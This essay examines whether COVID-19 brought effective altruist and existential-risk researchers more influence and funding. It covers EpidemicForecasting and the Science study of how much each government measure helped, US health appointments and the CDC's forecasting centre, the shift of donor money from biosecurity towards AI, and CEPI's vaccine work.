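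Inglesby had this kind of access long before COVID-19. The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Tom Inglesby* lists him as chair of a CDC advisory board on preparedness from 2010 to 2019. He had also advised the departments of health, defense and homeland security, and often testified before Congress. The pandemic made officials want more advice from someone they already consulted. Most effective altruists and existential-risk researchers had no such history, so their experience is a better test of whether the pandemic gave people new access to government.

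### EpidemicForecasting

In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put aside his work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and spent a year on COVID-19. Kulveit and Leech explain why in the introduction to a series of posts about the experience. People who try to prevent existential catastrophes rarely find out whether their ideas are right, because the catastrophe may be decades away or may never come. Many of those ideas concern how governments and universities behave in a crisis, and COVID-19 could test them within weeks.

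Kulveit, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jan K, expected epidemic modellers to fail decision-makers. They would keep raw results to themselves and compete to advise prestigious clients such as the CDC, leaving poorer countries with little help. They would treat confirmed cases as the true number of infections. Many would also publish a single forecast that included a guess about government policy, which is of little use to a government still choosing its policy.

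He spent about two weeks trying to persuade people in better positions to do something. He then started EpidemicForecasting with colleagues from the institute and friends from the Czech effective altruism group. (He also bet against the stock market and, he says, made ten times his money in two weeks.)

Skilled forecasters on the project estimated unknown quantities, such as the real number of infected people, for a few countries. The team used simple models to extend these estimates to the rest of the world, then fed the results into a large epidemic model. A public website showed what might happen in each country under no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. Kulveit says the site was popular in some countries, though not in English-speaking ones. He also says that for a time it had the world's best estimates of true infections, but he gives no comparison with other estimates.

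The team soon received more requests for help than it could handle, so it chose clients by the number of people they served. It advised several provincial governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. It turned down others, including the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

The team also advised a large vaccine manufacturer on where to hold trials. The final stage of a vaccine trial can finish only when enough participants have caught the disease, so a company wants sites where the virus will be spreading. It must choose those sites weeks or months ahead, and a lockdown may stop the outbreak in the meantime. A good forecast could save months. But the virus was common in so many places that the choice of site mattered little, and Kulveit concedes that the work probably made little difference.

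Kulveit nevertheless estimates that the efforts he describes, including his work in Czechia, made up between a "large portion" and a "majority" of what effective altruists achieved against COVID-19 in its first 18 months. Both the client list and this estimate are his own, and agreements to keep advice confidential make them hard to check, though he credits dozens of collaborators by name.

### How much did each restriction help?

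Outsiders can check the project's best-known research. In March 2020 the team began to estimate how much each government measure slowed the virus. Modellers at Imperial College London published a famous estimate of the measures' combined effect on 30 March, but they had too little data to separate the effects of individual measures. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) tried to do so in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, which the journal *Science* published that December. The lead authors and Kulveit, the senior author, all worked at or were affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute.

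They used data from 34 European countries and seven others between 22 January and 30 May 2020. Governments introduced measures such as school closures and bans on gatherings at different times and in different orders, which helped separate the effect of one measure from another. For an average pair of measures, the data contained 504 days, added up across countries, on which only one was in force. Two authors independently looked up the dates of each country's measures, paid contractors entered them again, and a researcher resolved any conflicts.

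The model worked backwards from confirmed cases and deaths to the number of new infections each day. From that it estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. The model assumed that each measure cuts the number by a certain proportion:

reproduction number = starting value × (1 − effect of measure 1) × (1 − effect of measure 2) × …

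The starting value is the reproduction number with no measures in force. The effects could differ somewhat between countries, which is partly why the results have wide ranges.

| Measure | Reduction in the reproduction number | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people or fewer | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 or fewer | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 or fewer | 42% | 17% to 60% |
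| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The average starting value was 3.3. Closing schools and universities leaves 62% of that, closing high-risk businesses leaves 82% of the remainder, and limiting gatherings to ten people leaves 58% of what remains then. The result is 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or about 0.97, so a typical country could probably have stopped the epidemic from growing without ordering people to stay at home.

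This was useful advice for a government that wanted to control the virus with as little disruption as possible, since stay-at-home orders, the harshest measure, seemed to add the least. It does not mean that lockdowns failed, because countries that issued these orders had nearly always taken the other steps already, and all the measures together cut the reproduction number by an estimated 77%.

Brauner and colleagues reran the analysis under 206 sets of assumptions. Limiting gatherings to ten people had a large effect (more than 35%) in 99% of these runs. The extra effect of a stay-at-home order was small (below 17.5%) in 96% of them.

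These tests cannot remove every problem with observational data. People may have become more careful on their own when they saw schools close, and the estimated effect of the closures would then include some of the benefit of that caution. Schools and universities nearly always closed at about the same time, so the analysis cannot show which mattered more. It also cannot predict the effect of reopening them. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, another research team ran Brauner's data through its own model and found generally smaller effects in a very similar order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

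Other scientists took the work seriously. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) studied Europe's later outbreaks, and its co-authors included Seth Flaxman and Samir Bhatt, who had worked on the Imperial estimate. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the *Science* paper had the seventh-highest attention score of anything the journal had published. That score, from a company called Altmetric, measures how much people discuss a paper, not whether ministers act on it. Kulveit says that civil servants in several governments used the study, but does not name the governments or the decisions.

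The published paper also left out the analysis that ministers might have needed most. An early version included an online survey about how much people disliked each restriction. Respondents compared, for example, two weeks of closed bars with a two-month mask mandate. The team could then weigh how much people disliked a measure against the infections it prevented. Kulveit says this version was hard to publish because it gave reviewers so much to object to, so the team removed the analysis. He thought a lesser journal would probably have accepted it, but that far fewer people would then have read the paper.

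### Advising the Czech government

Kulveit had much better access in his own country. In March 2020 he helped design a new Czech contact-tracing system. He and his collaborators later sat on the small committee that designed PES, a scheme meant to tighten and loosen restrictions automatically as measures of risk changed. They then helped create and run an expert group similar to the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies. The Czech group guided the country's policy from March to June 2021. He estimates he spent between the high tens and the low hundreds of hours in meetings with members of the government.

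He also gained a public following. According to Jan K's post, most of the Czech journalists who covered the pandemic followed his personal Facebook page, and news outlets sometimes ran stories based entirely on what he wrote there. About half a million people, or 5% of the population, read his most popular newspaper article.

This is the clearest case of an existential-risk researcher gaining standing during the pandemic. His promise to keep the discussions confidential makes it harder to say what he did with that standing. Kulveit and Leech are "fairly confident" that the team saved at least one country from bad policy during at least one wave of infection, and moderately confident that it led several countries to slightly better decisions. They say the bodies the team consulted with included the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and several WHO offices.

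Czechia's results make the stronger of these claims hard to assess. By the spring of 2021 the country had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world. The advice may still have been good, because the expert group began work after most of those deaths and a government can ignore its advisers. PES could help only if ministers followed it even when that meant doing something unpopular. But the death rate and the list of committees aren't enough to tell how much worse things would have been without Kulveit.

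### Right early, but with little effect in Washington

Kulveit was less pleased with the record in the United States. He thought the American rationalist community had been right early about important things, including masks, and that its members had protected themselves and their friends well. But he faulted it for failing to improve US policy in the first wave, because it was only a few contacts away from people in power. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Johns Hopkins centre, whose staff knew people at the top of the public health agencies.

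This explanation assumes that good advice reached the centre but not the government. On masks, the bloggers had not persuaded even the centre, although their movement's largest donor funded it. In early March 2020 the centre's own experts were still recommending against homemade masks. This distance had a good reason, because Open Philanthropy funded the centre partly to make it more independent, and officials would have had little reason to trust a health institute that took its views on masks from its donor's friends.

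Kulveit compared the American failure with the successful campaign of Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer and speaker with no connection to the online rationalists. Czechs had started sewing their own masks, and nearly the whole country was wearing them within a week or so. Ludwig then promoted the idea abroad through the Masks4All movement. Kulveit thinks Ludwig got people in Western countries to wear masks weeks earlier, though he admits that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. If Kulveit is right, Ludwig did more to promote masks with a simple message and no institute behind him than a network with well-placed friends did.

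Kulveit also says his project lacked the money to build a public forecast of later waves. By about June 2020, the team had estimates of how restrictions and the seasons affected the virus, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. He believes that with another $100,000 to $500,000, it could have warned Western countries of those waves about three months ahead.

A large funder from outside effective altruism agreed to help, but Oxford could not accept the money in a way that would let the team hire forecasters in time. The team tried to receive the money through a charity instead, but the funder could support only charities it had vetted, and thought the vetting too slow and costly for a $100,000 gift. No effective altruist funder stepped in. Kulveit, who declares an obvious conflict of interest, thinks his project had arguably achieved more than any COVID-19 project that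 Open Philanthropy funded.

The donors may have had reasons that do not appear in his account. The forecast was difficult, and the published evidence does not quite support the three-month figure. When Brauner and colleagues tested their model on countries it had not seen, its forecasts were reliable for up to two months, with uncertainty growing over that time. Still, an early supporter, Tim Telleen-Lawton, had paid for the first stage of the project, and modest further funding for a team with a paper forthcoming in *Science* would not have been reckless. The episode suggests that even a rich movement with a strong interest in pandemics was slow to fund its own people during one.

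### Dominic Cummings and the bloggers

Kulveit says that LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, influenced the British government through a single reader, Dominic Cummings. Cummings was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, until November 2020. Kulveit does not say which LessWrong post Cummings read or which decision it changed.

Cummings's blog shows that he shared some of the network's interests. In March 2019 he wrote that an accident at a high-security laboratory could start a pandemic, which also worried existential-risk researchers. In January 2020 he used the blog to invite "weirdos and misfits" to apply for jobs in Downing Street. But he has exaggerated his foresight. In May 2020 he told reporters that he had written about the threat of coronaviruses the year before. Journalists found from archived copies of the 2019 post that he had added the passage about coronaviruses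 in spring 2020.

A year later Cummings told a parliamentary inquiry that the government should have locked down sooner and that tens of thousands of people had died needlessly. Kulveit was surprised that Cummings's description of a government in disarray matched what he himself had seen in Prague. Writers who took the virus seriously in February could plausibly have helped Cummings to do the same. But by mid-March Downing Street also had the Imperial modelling, warnings from its own data scientists and news from Italian hospitals. Any of these could explain why Cummings pressed for a change of policy, and he was one of several people who did.

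### 1Day Sooner and the challenge trial

Campaigners also tried to influence Britain from outside. 1Day Sooner, a group with close ties to effective altruism, formed in spring 2020 to represent people willing to be infected for research. Human challenge trials take fewer people and less time than ordinary vaccine trials because researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for participants to catch the disease. Tens of thousands of people signed up with 1Day Sooner, which pressed governments to allow these trials.

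The British government agreed to fund challenge studies, announcing £33.6 million for them in October 2020. Researchers led by Imperial College London exposed the first volunteers to the virus in March 2021. Thirty-six healthy young adults took part, including Alastair Fraser-Urquhart, who had campaigned with 1Day Sooner. About half caught the virus, and none became seriously ill.

The scientists and the company that ran the trial had been doing similar studies with influenza for years. The campaign group 1Day Sooner did not run it, but helped show ministers and ethics committees that well-informed people wanted to volunteer. This probably made the trial easier to approve, though the government might well have supported it anyway. The trial also came too late for its original purpose, because regulators had already approved the first vaccines in December 2020. It established how much virus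 was needed to infect someone and then followed the course of the infection, but did not test a vaccine.

### Who received government posts

Formal posts are easier to verify than informal influence. Several people from the institutes that Open Philanthropy funded, or with other links to the network, joined the US government after Joe Biden took office in January 2021.

| Person | Earlier career | Link to the network | Post | Dates | Other likely reasons for the choice |
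|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Inglesby | Director of the Johns Hopkins centre; chair of a CDC advisory board, 2010–2019 | Led the institute that received Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grants | Senior adviser on COVID-19 at the health department, then White House adviser on testing | February 2021 to spring 2022 | Years of advice to federal agencies; work on the Biden transition |
| Beth Cameron | White House, Pentagon and State Department; then vice-president at NTI | Ran the NTI biosecurity programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund | Senior director for global health security and biodefense, National Security Council | January 2021 to spring 2022 | Had already done the same job; volunteered on the Biden transition |
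| Jason Matheny | Director of an intelligence research agency; founder of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University | Research on human extinction; Open Philanthropy money for the Georgetown centre | Three White House posts on technology and national security | March 2021 to June 2022 | Experience of running a government research agency |
| Caitlin Rivers | Epidemiologist at the Johns Hopkins centre | Worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy | Associate director of the CDC's forecasting centre | From August 2021; still there in April 2022 | Wrote the original proposal for the forecasting centre |
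| Marc Lipsitch | Harvard epidemiologist; founder of a centre on the spread of disease | Wrote a commentary on the 2017 definition of global catastrophic biological risks | Director for science at the CDC's forecasting centre | From August 2021; still there in April 2022 | A leading researcher on epidemics |

Inglesby's rise was the most closely tied to the pandemic. He worked on the response at the health department from February 2021, then moved to the White House that December, as Omicron spread. According to a WHO biography, he was the White House's national coordinator for COVID testing. His centre announced at the time that he would return in the spring. He was back by 13 May 2022, when the Johns Hopkins School of Public Health (2022) broadcast an interview with him about what he had learned in government.

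Cameron's appointment shows how COVID-19 could make an office more important without bringing a new person into government. She had already been senior director for global health security and biodefense, according to The Cipher Brief's *Elizabeth (Beth) E. Cameron, PhD*, and had worked on a White House Ebola task force from 2014 to 2016. The Trump administration cut the senior director post in 2018. City A.M.'s *Biden names national security official to oversee global health security* reported that Biden, then the incoming president, would restore it and hire Cameron. The pandemic was a strong reason to bring back the office, and her experience made her an obvious choice to run it.

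Her employers explained her appointment differently. In their *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, the two leaders of NTI praised the "foresight and impact" her team had shown, and gave the Global Health Security Index as an example. That index had ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but its record as a forecast did not prevent her appointment.

Cameron worked on the international response, including a global COVID-19 summit and efforts to raise money for future pandemics. The Hill's *Top health official to depart White House* reported that Raj Panjabi, who coordinated the government's work on malaria, would replace her in the spring of 2022. By early June she had joined Brown University. Brown University School of Public Health's *National Security Council and White House Pandemic Preparedness Leader to Join Brown* (2022) reported that she would split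 her time between the university and an advisory role at the US Agency for International Development.

Matheny has the strongest link to existential-risk research of anyone in the table. In 2007 he published a paper on how to reduce the risk of human extinction, and his official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) includes time at Oxford University. But the White House hired him to work on technology and national security, not pandemics. A news report posted by CSET, the Georgetown centre he founded, gives his three titles, which all concern those subjects. He had served on earlier White House committees on biosecurity and artificial intelligence, and had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds high-risk research for US spy agencies, so he would have been a strong candidate without COVID-19. In July 2022 he became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation.

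A looser definition of the network would lengthen the list by including people such as Avril Haines, who took part in the Event 201 pandemic simulation in October 2019 and became director of national intelligence in January 2021. But a few hours in a simulation do not explain her appointment. She had been deputy national security adviser under President Obama, and the organizers invited her because she was already important.

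All four pandemic posts in the table went to specialists in epidemics or health security, and none went to anyone from existential-risk research. Effective altruists without such credentials tried other routes. Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience pressed for policy changes in London. Governments had sensible reasons to prefer the specialists. Someone who has to organise national testing within a month needs to know how the health department works, and an official who already has a security clearance can start sooner.

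Open Philanthropy could still claim some credit, since it had funded institutes where Inglesby, Cameron, Matheny and Rivers worked. The grants may have helped them do work that officials noticed. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the Johns Hopkins centre partly because the centre's former staff were already going into government, so some of these people would probably have received posts without the grants.

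Inglesby, Cameron and Matheny each spent only about 15 months in the White House posts listed in the table, and all three had left them by the end of June 2022. Inglesby's return was planned, and few senior White House staff stay for a whole term, so the short stays are not a sign of failure. Any influence the three had on pandemic policy after that depended largely on the offices they left behind and on their successors. Other appointees, such as Rivers and Lipsitch, were trying to build something that would last longer.

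### The CDC's forecasting centre

The idea of a national centre for forecasting epidemics came partly from the Johns Hopkins centre. In the *Harvard Crimson*, Kim credits Rivers with the original proposal. In the summer of 2020, she and Dylan George, an expert on biological threats who had worked in the Obama White House, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needed an equivalent of the National Weather Service for disease. Weather forecasters work all year and improve by checking their predictions against what happens, whereas most epidemic modellers were academics who dropped their other work when an outbreak began and went back to it afterwards.

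The new administration adopted the idea quickly. On 18 August 2021, the CDC (2021) announced the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which would predict the course of outbreaks, connect data sources that did not work together, and inform officials and the public. George became director for operations, Lipsitch director for science, and Rivers associate director. Rebecca Kahn, a researcher from Lipsitch's group at Harvard, became senior scientist.

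Fortune (2021) reported that the agency had picked outsiders from universities and business to run the centre. This was unusual access for people who had been advising the government from outside. Some kept ties to their previous employers. Rivers came on secondment from Johns Hopkins (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). Lipsitch and Kahn kept part-time positions at Harvard, where Lipsitch also remained director of the research centre he had founded (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Rebecca Kahn to help establish new CDC center*, 2021). George left her job as a vice-president at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company (Government Executive, *CDC to Launch New Disease Forecasting Center*, 2021).

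The centre began with $200 million from the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion pandemic recovery law. This was a large sum for epidemic modelling, but only about 0.01% of the law's total. By the official launch on 19 April 2022, the CDC had awarded $26 million to universities and federal partners for better forecasting methods (CDC, 2022). Before the launch, in December 2021, the centre helped to assemble models of the coming Omicron wave and made early estimates of the variant's severity, which gave officials some time to prepare.

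At the forecasting centre's launch, its leaders complained that poor data had made the American epidemic hard to predict (Johnson 2022). Lipsitch said the United States should consider regularly testing samples of its population to find out who had been infected, as Britain did. Rivers said the CDC needed better access to data from states and hospitals. Unlike a weather service, which can install its own instruments, the centre depended on states and hospitals to share their data, and skilled modelling could not make up for data it didn't receive.

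The centre has survived into the second Trump administration, but with losses. Emory University reported, before the budget for the 2026 fiscal year was approved, that weekend cuts to the centre had damaged efforts to predict outbreaks. The cuts may have been part of a mass firing across the health department in October 2025. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reported that the government later reversed more than half of those dismissals, but that the CDC had lost about a quarter of its staff over the year. It is unclear how many of the forecasting centre's employees lost their jobs permanently.

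The centre has continued to publish forecasts. It updated CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024) on 28 August 2026 with estimates of whether COVID-19 was growing or shrinking nationally and in each state. Its website also offers forecasts for COVID-19 and for RSV, a common respiratory virus, and a tool that simulates measles outbreaks. These routine products are close to what Rivers and George had asked for.

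Other parts of the government's early-warning system have weakened, however. The CDC sent only six Health Alert Network messages in 2025, many fewer than usual, according to KIOS's *A drop in CDC health alerts leaves doctors 'flying blind'* (2026). A health department spokesman denied that the agency had pulled back. By then Rivers had returned to Johns Hopkins and started a newsletter, FOI Clinical, as some outside organisations tried to fill the gap.

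The government also continues to pay for forecasting at universities. In November 2026 the CDC gave the University of Texas at Austin a five-year agreement to set up one of six new flu forecasting centres (Yarbrough 2026, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*). The centre will forecast ordinary flu seasons and rehearse responses to a flu pandemic. Its leader, Lauren Ancel Meyers, made the same comparison with weather forecasting that Rivers and George had made six years earlier. She and her colleagues have worked with the CDC and other public health agencies for two decades.

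## Did donors and states put more money behind them?

COVID-19 brought very large sums into vaccines, tests and hospital care, but little of that money went to the groups that had warned of a pandemic. Grants to those groups are a better measure of whether donors valued their work than total pandemic spending. These biosecurity grants did grow, but most of the growth came after 2024 and had more to do with AI than with COVID-19.

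### Biosecurity fell behind AI

In 2019, before the pandemic, effective altruist donors spent about $41 million on biosecurity and $40 million on risks from AI, each about a tenth of the movement's giving, according to a rough estimate. In 2024, Open Philanthropy spent more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity, according to totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

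| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity's share of the two | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $41m | about $40m | 51% | All effective altruist donors (rough estimate) |
| 2024 | $30m | $168m | 15% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $65m | $351m | 16% | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $150m so far | over $1bn expected for the full year | roughly 13% | Coefficient Giving |

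The rows are not strictly comparable. The AI figures for 2024 to 2026 cover technical research, security and training people for the field, so they may leave out some policy work. The last row compares part of a year's biosecurity grants with a full year's expected AI grants, so biosecurity's final share may be larger than shown. The totals also count commitments, so a few large multi-year grants can inflate a single year's total.

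Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, sorted Open Philanthropy's published grants by cause. A quick analysis suggested that money for AI had risen over about five years, while money for the funder's other work on long-term risks had stayed about the same. Biosecurity money could still have jumped for a year or two after COVID-19 and fallen back before 2024, but a large and lasting rise would probably have been visible.

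Published grants are an unreliable basis for such a count because Open Philanthropy publishes many grants late and some never. Jacco revised the post after learning that the grants database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Outside estimates of AI funding have the same problem. A table in the discussion of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million, well under half of its own figure.

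Funding totals also depend on how grants are labelled. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists seven awards between April and September 2024, worth $9.9 million in all, on its page *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. But the two largest have other main headings, one under AI and one under scientific research. Counting only the grants with biosecurity as their main heading gives $1.2 million. The AI grant went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and Open Philanthropy files it under biosecurity.

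Open Philanthropy also ran a separate programme for pandemic science, which funded research on infectious disease, detection and treatments. *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* reports 16 grants worth more than $36 million. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports that the main programme made more than 120 grants worth over $200 million, and says that COVID-19 "strengthened our resolve" to prevent anything worse. In 2024, however, Open Philanthropy gave biosecurity less than effective altruist donors as a whole had probably given in 2019.

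### Why the money came in 2025 and 2026

Biosecurity grants then more than doubled in 2025. They grew faster than the funder's total giving, which rose by over 50% to more than $1 billion (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Biosecurity still received only about 6% of that total. By the autumn of 2026, that year's biosecurity grants had passed $150 million, five times the amount for all of 2024.

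Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying mainly because it thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants the organisations it supports to be large enough to use the donors' money well. Berger expects the AI boom to greatly increase philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May. The funder said that some of the biggest risks to humanity may come from viruses engineered with AI tools or from mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in ordinary life. Existential-risk researchers have similar priorities, but COVID-19 did little to support their fear of engineered germs. Progress in AI has probably done more than the pandemic to persuade donors.

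The funder has also become much quicker, at least on AI. In 2020 Jan Kulveit's EpidemicForecasting could not find a donor in the movement to provide $100,000 to $500,000 for a forecast of later waves. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an AI safety institute, 12 days after first discussing it with him. It committed $352 million to AI in August alone, more than five times what biosecurity had received in all of 2025. One new AI organisation, Resolution, received $160 million.

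Biosecurity's share of donors' money fell steeply after 2020. It would have risen if donors had taken COVID-19 as proof that pandemics deserved more of their money relative to AI. These comparisons do not show that biosecurity was short of money, though, because a field can absorb only so much at once and there may have been fewer good projects to fund. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of its own staff limits what it can achieve more than anything else does.

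### A smaller grant for Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's main grant from Open Philanthropy shrank, even though the center had run Clade X and Event 201 and officials and journalists turned to its staff throughout the pandemic.

| Award | Length | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 3 years | $16,000,000 | $5.3m |
| September 2019 | 3 years | $20,192,755 | $6.7m |
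| March 2023 | 3 years | $10,000,000 | $3.3m |

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the smaller sum when it announced the 2023 grant. The grant may have been smaller partly because the 2019 grant also paid for the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, an early-career fellowship. If Open Philanthropy later funded the fellowship separately, its support for the centre's other work fell by less than half. It also changed the recorded amount of the 2019 grant in July 2022, possibly after adding money.

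The centre may also have needed less, since its much higher public profile could help it raise money elsewhere. The funder may have decided that its money would achieve more at smaller groups that shared its priorities more closely. A fall in the funder's assets could also have contributed, since technology shares dropped sharply in 2022. The public grant descriptions don't show which of these mattered.

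Whatever the reason, the annual amount was lower in 2023 than in 2017, even before adjusting for inflation. The centre's standing with government rose during the pandemic, but its largest known effective altruist backer did not give it a bigger core grant.

### The groups that did receive more

Open Philanthropy listed 25 biosecurity and related grants from roughly 2023 to 2025, worth about $34.4 million. Four organisations received about 70% of the money.

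- SecureBio, an American research group, received $8 million in three grants. Of this, $3.43 million went to its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material from sources such as wastewater to look for new pathogens.
- The Council on Strategic Risks, a policy institute in Washington, received almost $6.7 million, mostly for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and running costs.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $5.1 million.
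- The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense received $4.6 million. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2015, had been for $300,000.

Of the groups on this list, only the commission had received large grants from Open Philanthropy before the pandemic. Drug developers also received some money, including $2.3 million to Exscientia for drugs that imitate one of the body's own antiviral proteins and $1 million to Eradivir for an influenza drug. Effective Altruism UK received $7,500 for a networking event. Johns Hopkins appears once on the list, with $86,981 for a scholars' programme. The list leaves out the centre's $10 million core grant, so it understates what the centre received.

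The academic institutes that studied existential risk did worse. A commenter on Jacco's post asked where the supposedly steady money for risks other than AI had gone, since some of the best-known groups were shrinking. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had become smaller, and ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster, had cut back heavily. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had closed, even though its researchers had advised governments and published in *Science* during the pandemic. The commenter did not attribute the closure to a lack of money.

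By 2026 Coefficient Giving's priorities had moved towards defences that work against any germ, with protective equipment and clean air among the top ones. It had already backed ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of respirators for essential workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours. Its call for projects also invited small practical ones, such as an air cleaner that uses household cloth when proper filters run out.

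COVID-19 probably influenced this list, because the virus spread mainly through the air. Another reason, unrelated to COVID-19, is that someone might design a pathogen to defeat vaccines and drugs, but it would still have to reach people's lungs.

In the same call, Coefficient Giving said it was much less likely to fund rapid diagnostics, broad-spectrum medicines and treatments that scientists can quickly adapt to a new germ, all of which fell outside the core programme. It may reasonably have left them to governments and companies with far more money. CEPI, the vaccine fund, had been working on this problem since before the pandemic.

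### CEPI prepared for a coronavirus

CEPI is the strongest example of preparation that worked, although effective altruists had little to do with it. It grew out of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. Scientists had designed promising Ebola vaccines years earlier, but no company had a good commercial reason to run expensive trials for a rare disease of poor countries. By the time a trial showed that one vaccine worked, the epidemic was nearly over.

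CEPI's founders wanted to pay for that neglected middle stage before the next outbreak. They launched the fund at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. India was also a founding partner. That month, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre its $16 million, about 3.5% of CEPI's launch funding.

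One of CEPI's first three target diseases was MERS, a severe illness caused by a coronavirus that people can catch from camels. The other two were Lassa fever and Nipah virus. In 2018 CEPI agreed to support four efforts that included a MERS vaccine:

- Inovio, for MERS and Lassa fever, up to $56 million;
- Themis, for MERS and Lassa fever, up to $37.5 million;
- IDT Biologika, for MERS, up to $36 million;
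- Oxford University and Janssen, for MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus, up to $19 million.

It also paid for "platform" technologies, which let a developer adapt a vaccine to a new germ by replacing only the germ-specific part. These were meant for the WHO's Disease X.

CEPI therefore already had contracts with suitable developers when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020. On 23 January, a week before the WHO declared an international emergency, CEPI announced support for three vaccines, from Inovio, the University of Queensland and the American company Moderna, which was working with the US National Institutes of Health.

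CEPI paid Moderna only about $1 million to make the first doses for testing in people. A volunteer received the first dose on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence came out. The US government soon put billions of dollars into the same vaccine, so CEPI's money mattered mainly because it came early.

Later in 2020, CEPI made larger commitments of nearly $400 million each to Novavax and to the vaccine that Oxford developed with AstraZeneca. It eventually backed more than a dozen candidates, some of which failed. Queensland stopped work on its original vaccine in December 2020 because it could cause false positives on HIV tests. Failures were to be expected, since nobody knew in early 2020 which designs would work, and the cost of funding several at once was small compared with the harm of delay.

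Moderna's and Oxford's vaccines are the best evidence that CEPI sped up development, because it helped fund both and both saved very many lives. Oxford's team had also worked on a MERS vaccine of the same type, so much of what it had learned carried over. But government laboratories and universities had done the basic research on coronaviruses with other money. BioNTech and Pfizer, which were the first to get full trial results and approval in a Western country, did not have CEPI's support. The world would therefore have had a vaccine in 2020 without the fund, but probably fewer candidates, and fewer that developers had promised to share with poor countries.

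### COVAX and the problem of sharing

CEPI's contracts usually required developers to make vaccines available to countries that needed them. This requirement became important in COVAX, the international effort to buy and share COVID-19 vaccines. CEPI led COVAX with the WHO and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. CEPI handled development and manufacturing, Gavi bought the vaccines, and UNICEF delivered most of the doses.

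COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. Rich countries had ordered most of the early supply directly from manufacturers, often before COVAX had the cash to compete. COVAX then relied heavily on doses from the Serum Institute of India, and India held back exports in the spring of 2021 during its own severe wave of infections. Novavax, one of CEPI's largest investments, got its vaccine approved too late to supply COVAX with more than a small number of doses.

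By the time it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. The organisations that ran it estimate that these doses prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries, which is a very large achievement for a scheme set up during an emergency. Many more people might have lived if the doses had come a year earlier, but no amount of early vaccine research could have ensured that while rich countries were free to buy first.

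### One hundred days

Most of the time spent developing the COVID-19 vaccines came after they were designed. Moderna gave its first volunteer a vaccine 65 days after the virus's sequence became public. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the sequence became public.

In 2021 CEPI proposed to cut the whole process of developing a vaccine to 100 days. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, led a group that turned this into a wider plan for the G7 that also covered tests and treatments. G7 leaders endorsed the plan, called the 100 Days Mission, at their summit in Cornwall that June. In October the G20, which also includes China, India and Brazil, backed the aim of shortening development from 300 days to 100.

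The plan is to do most of the work before an outbreak. About 25 virus families are known to infect people, and a vaccine against one member of a family can serve as a template for vaccines against its relatives. Scientists would make prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families and test them for safety. Governments would keep trial sites and factories ready, and regulators would agree beforehand on what evidence they needed. Once a new virus appeared, developers would swap its genetic sequence into the nearest prototype.

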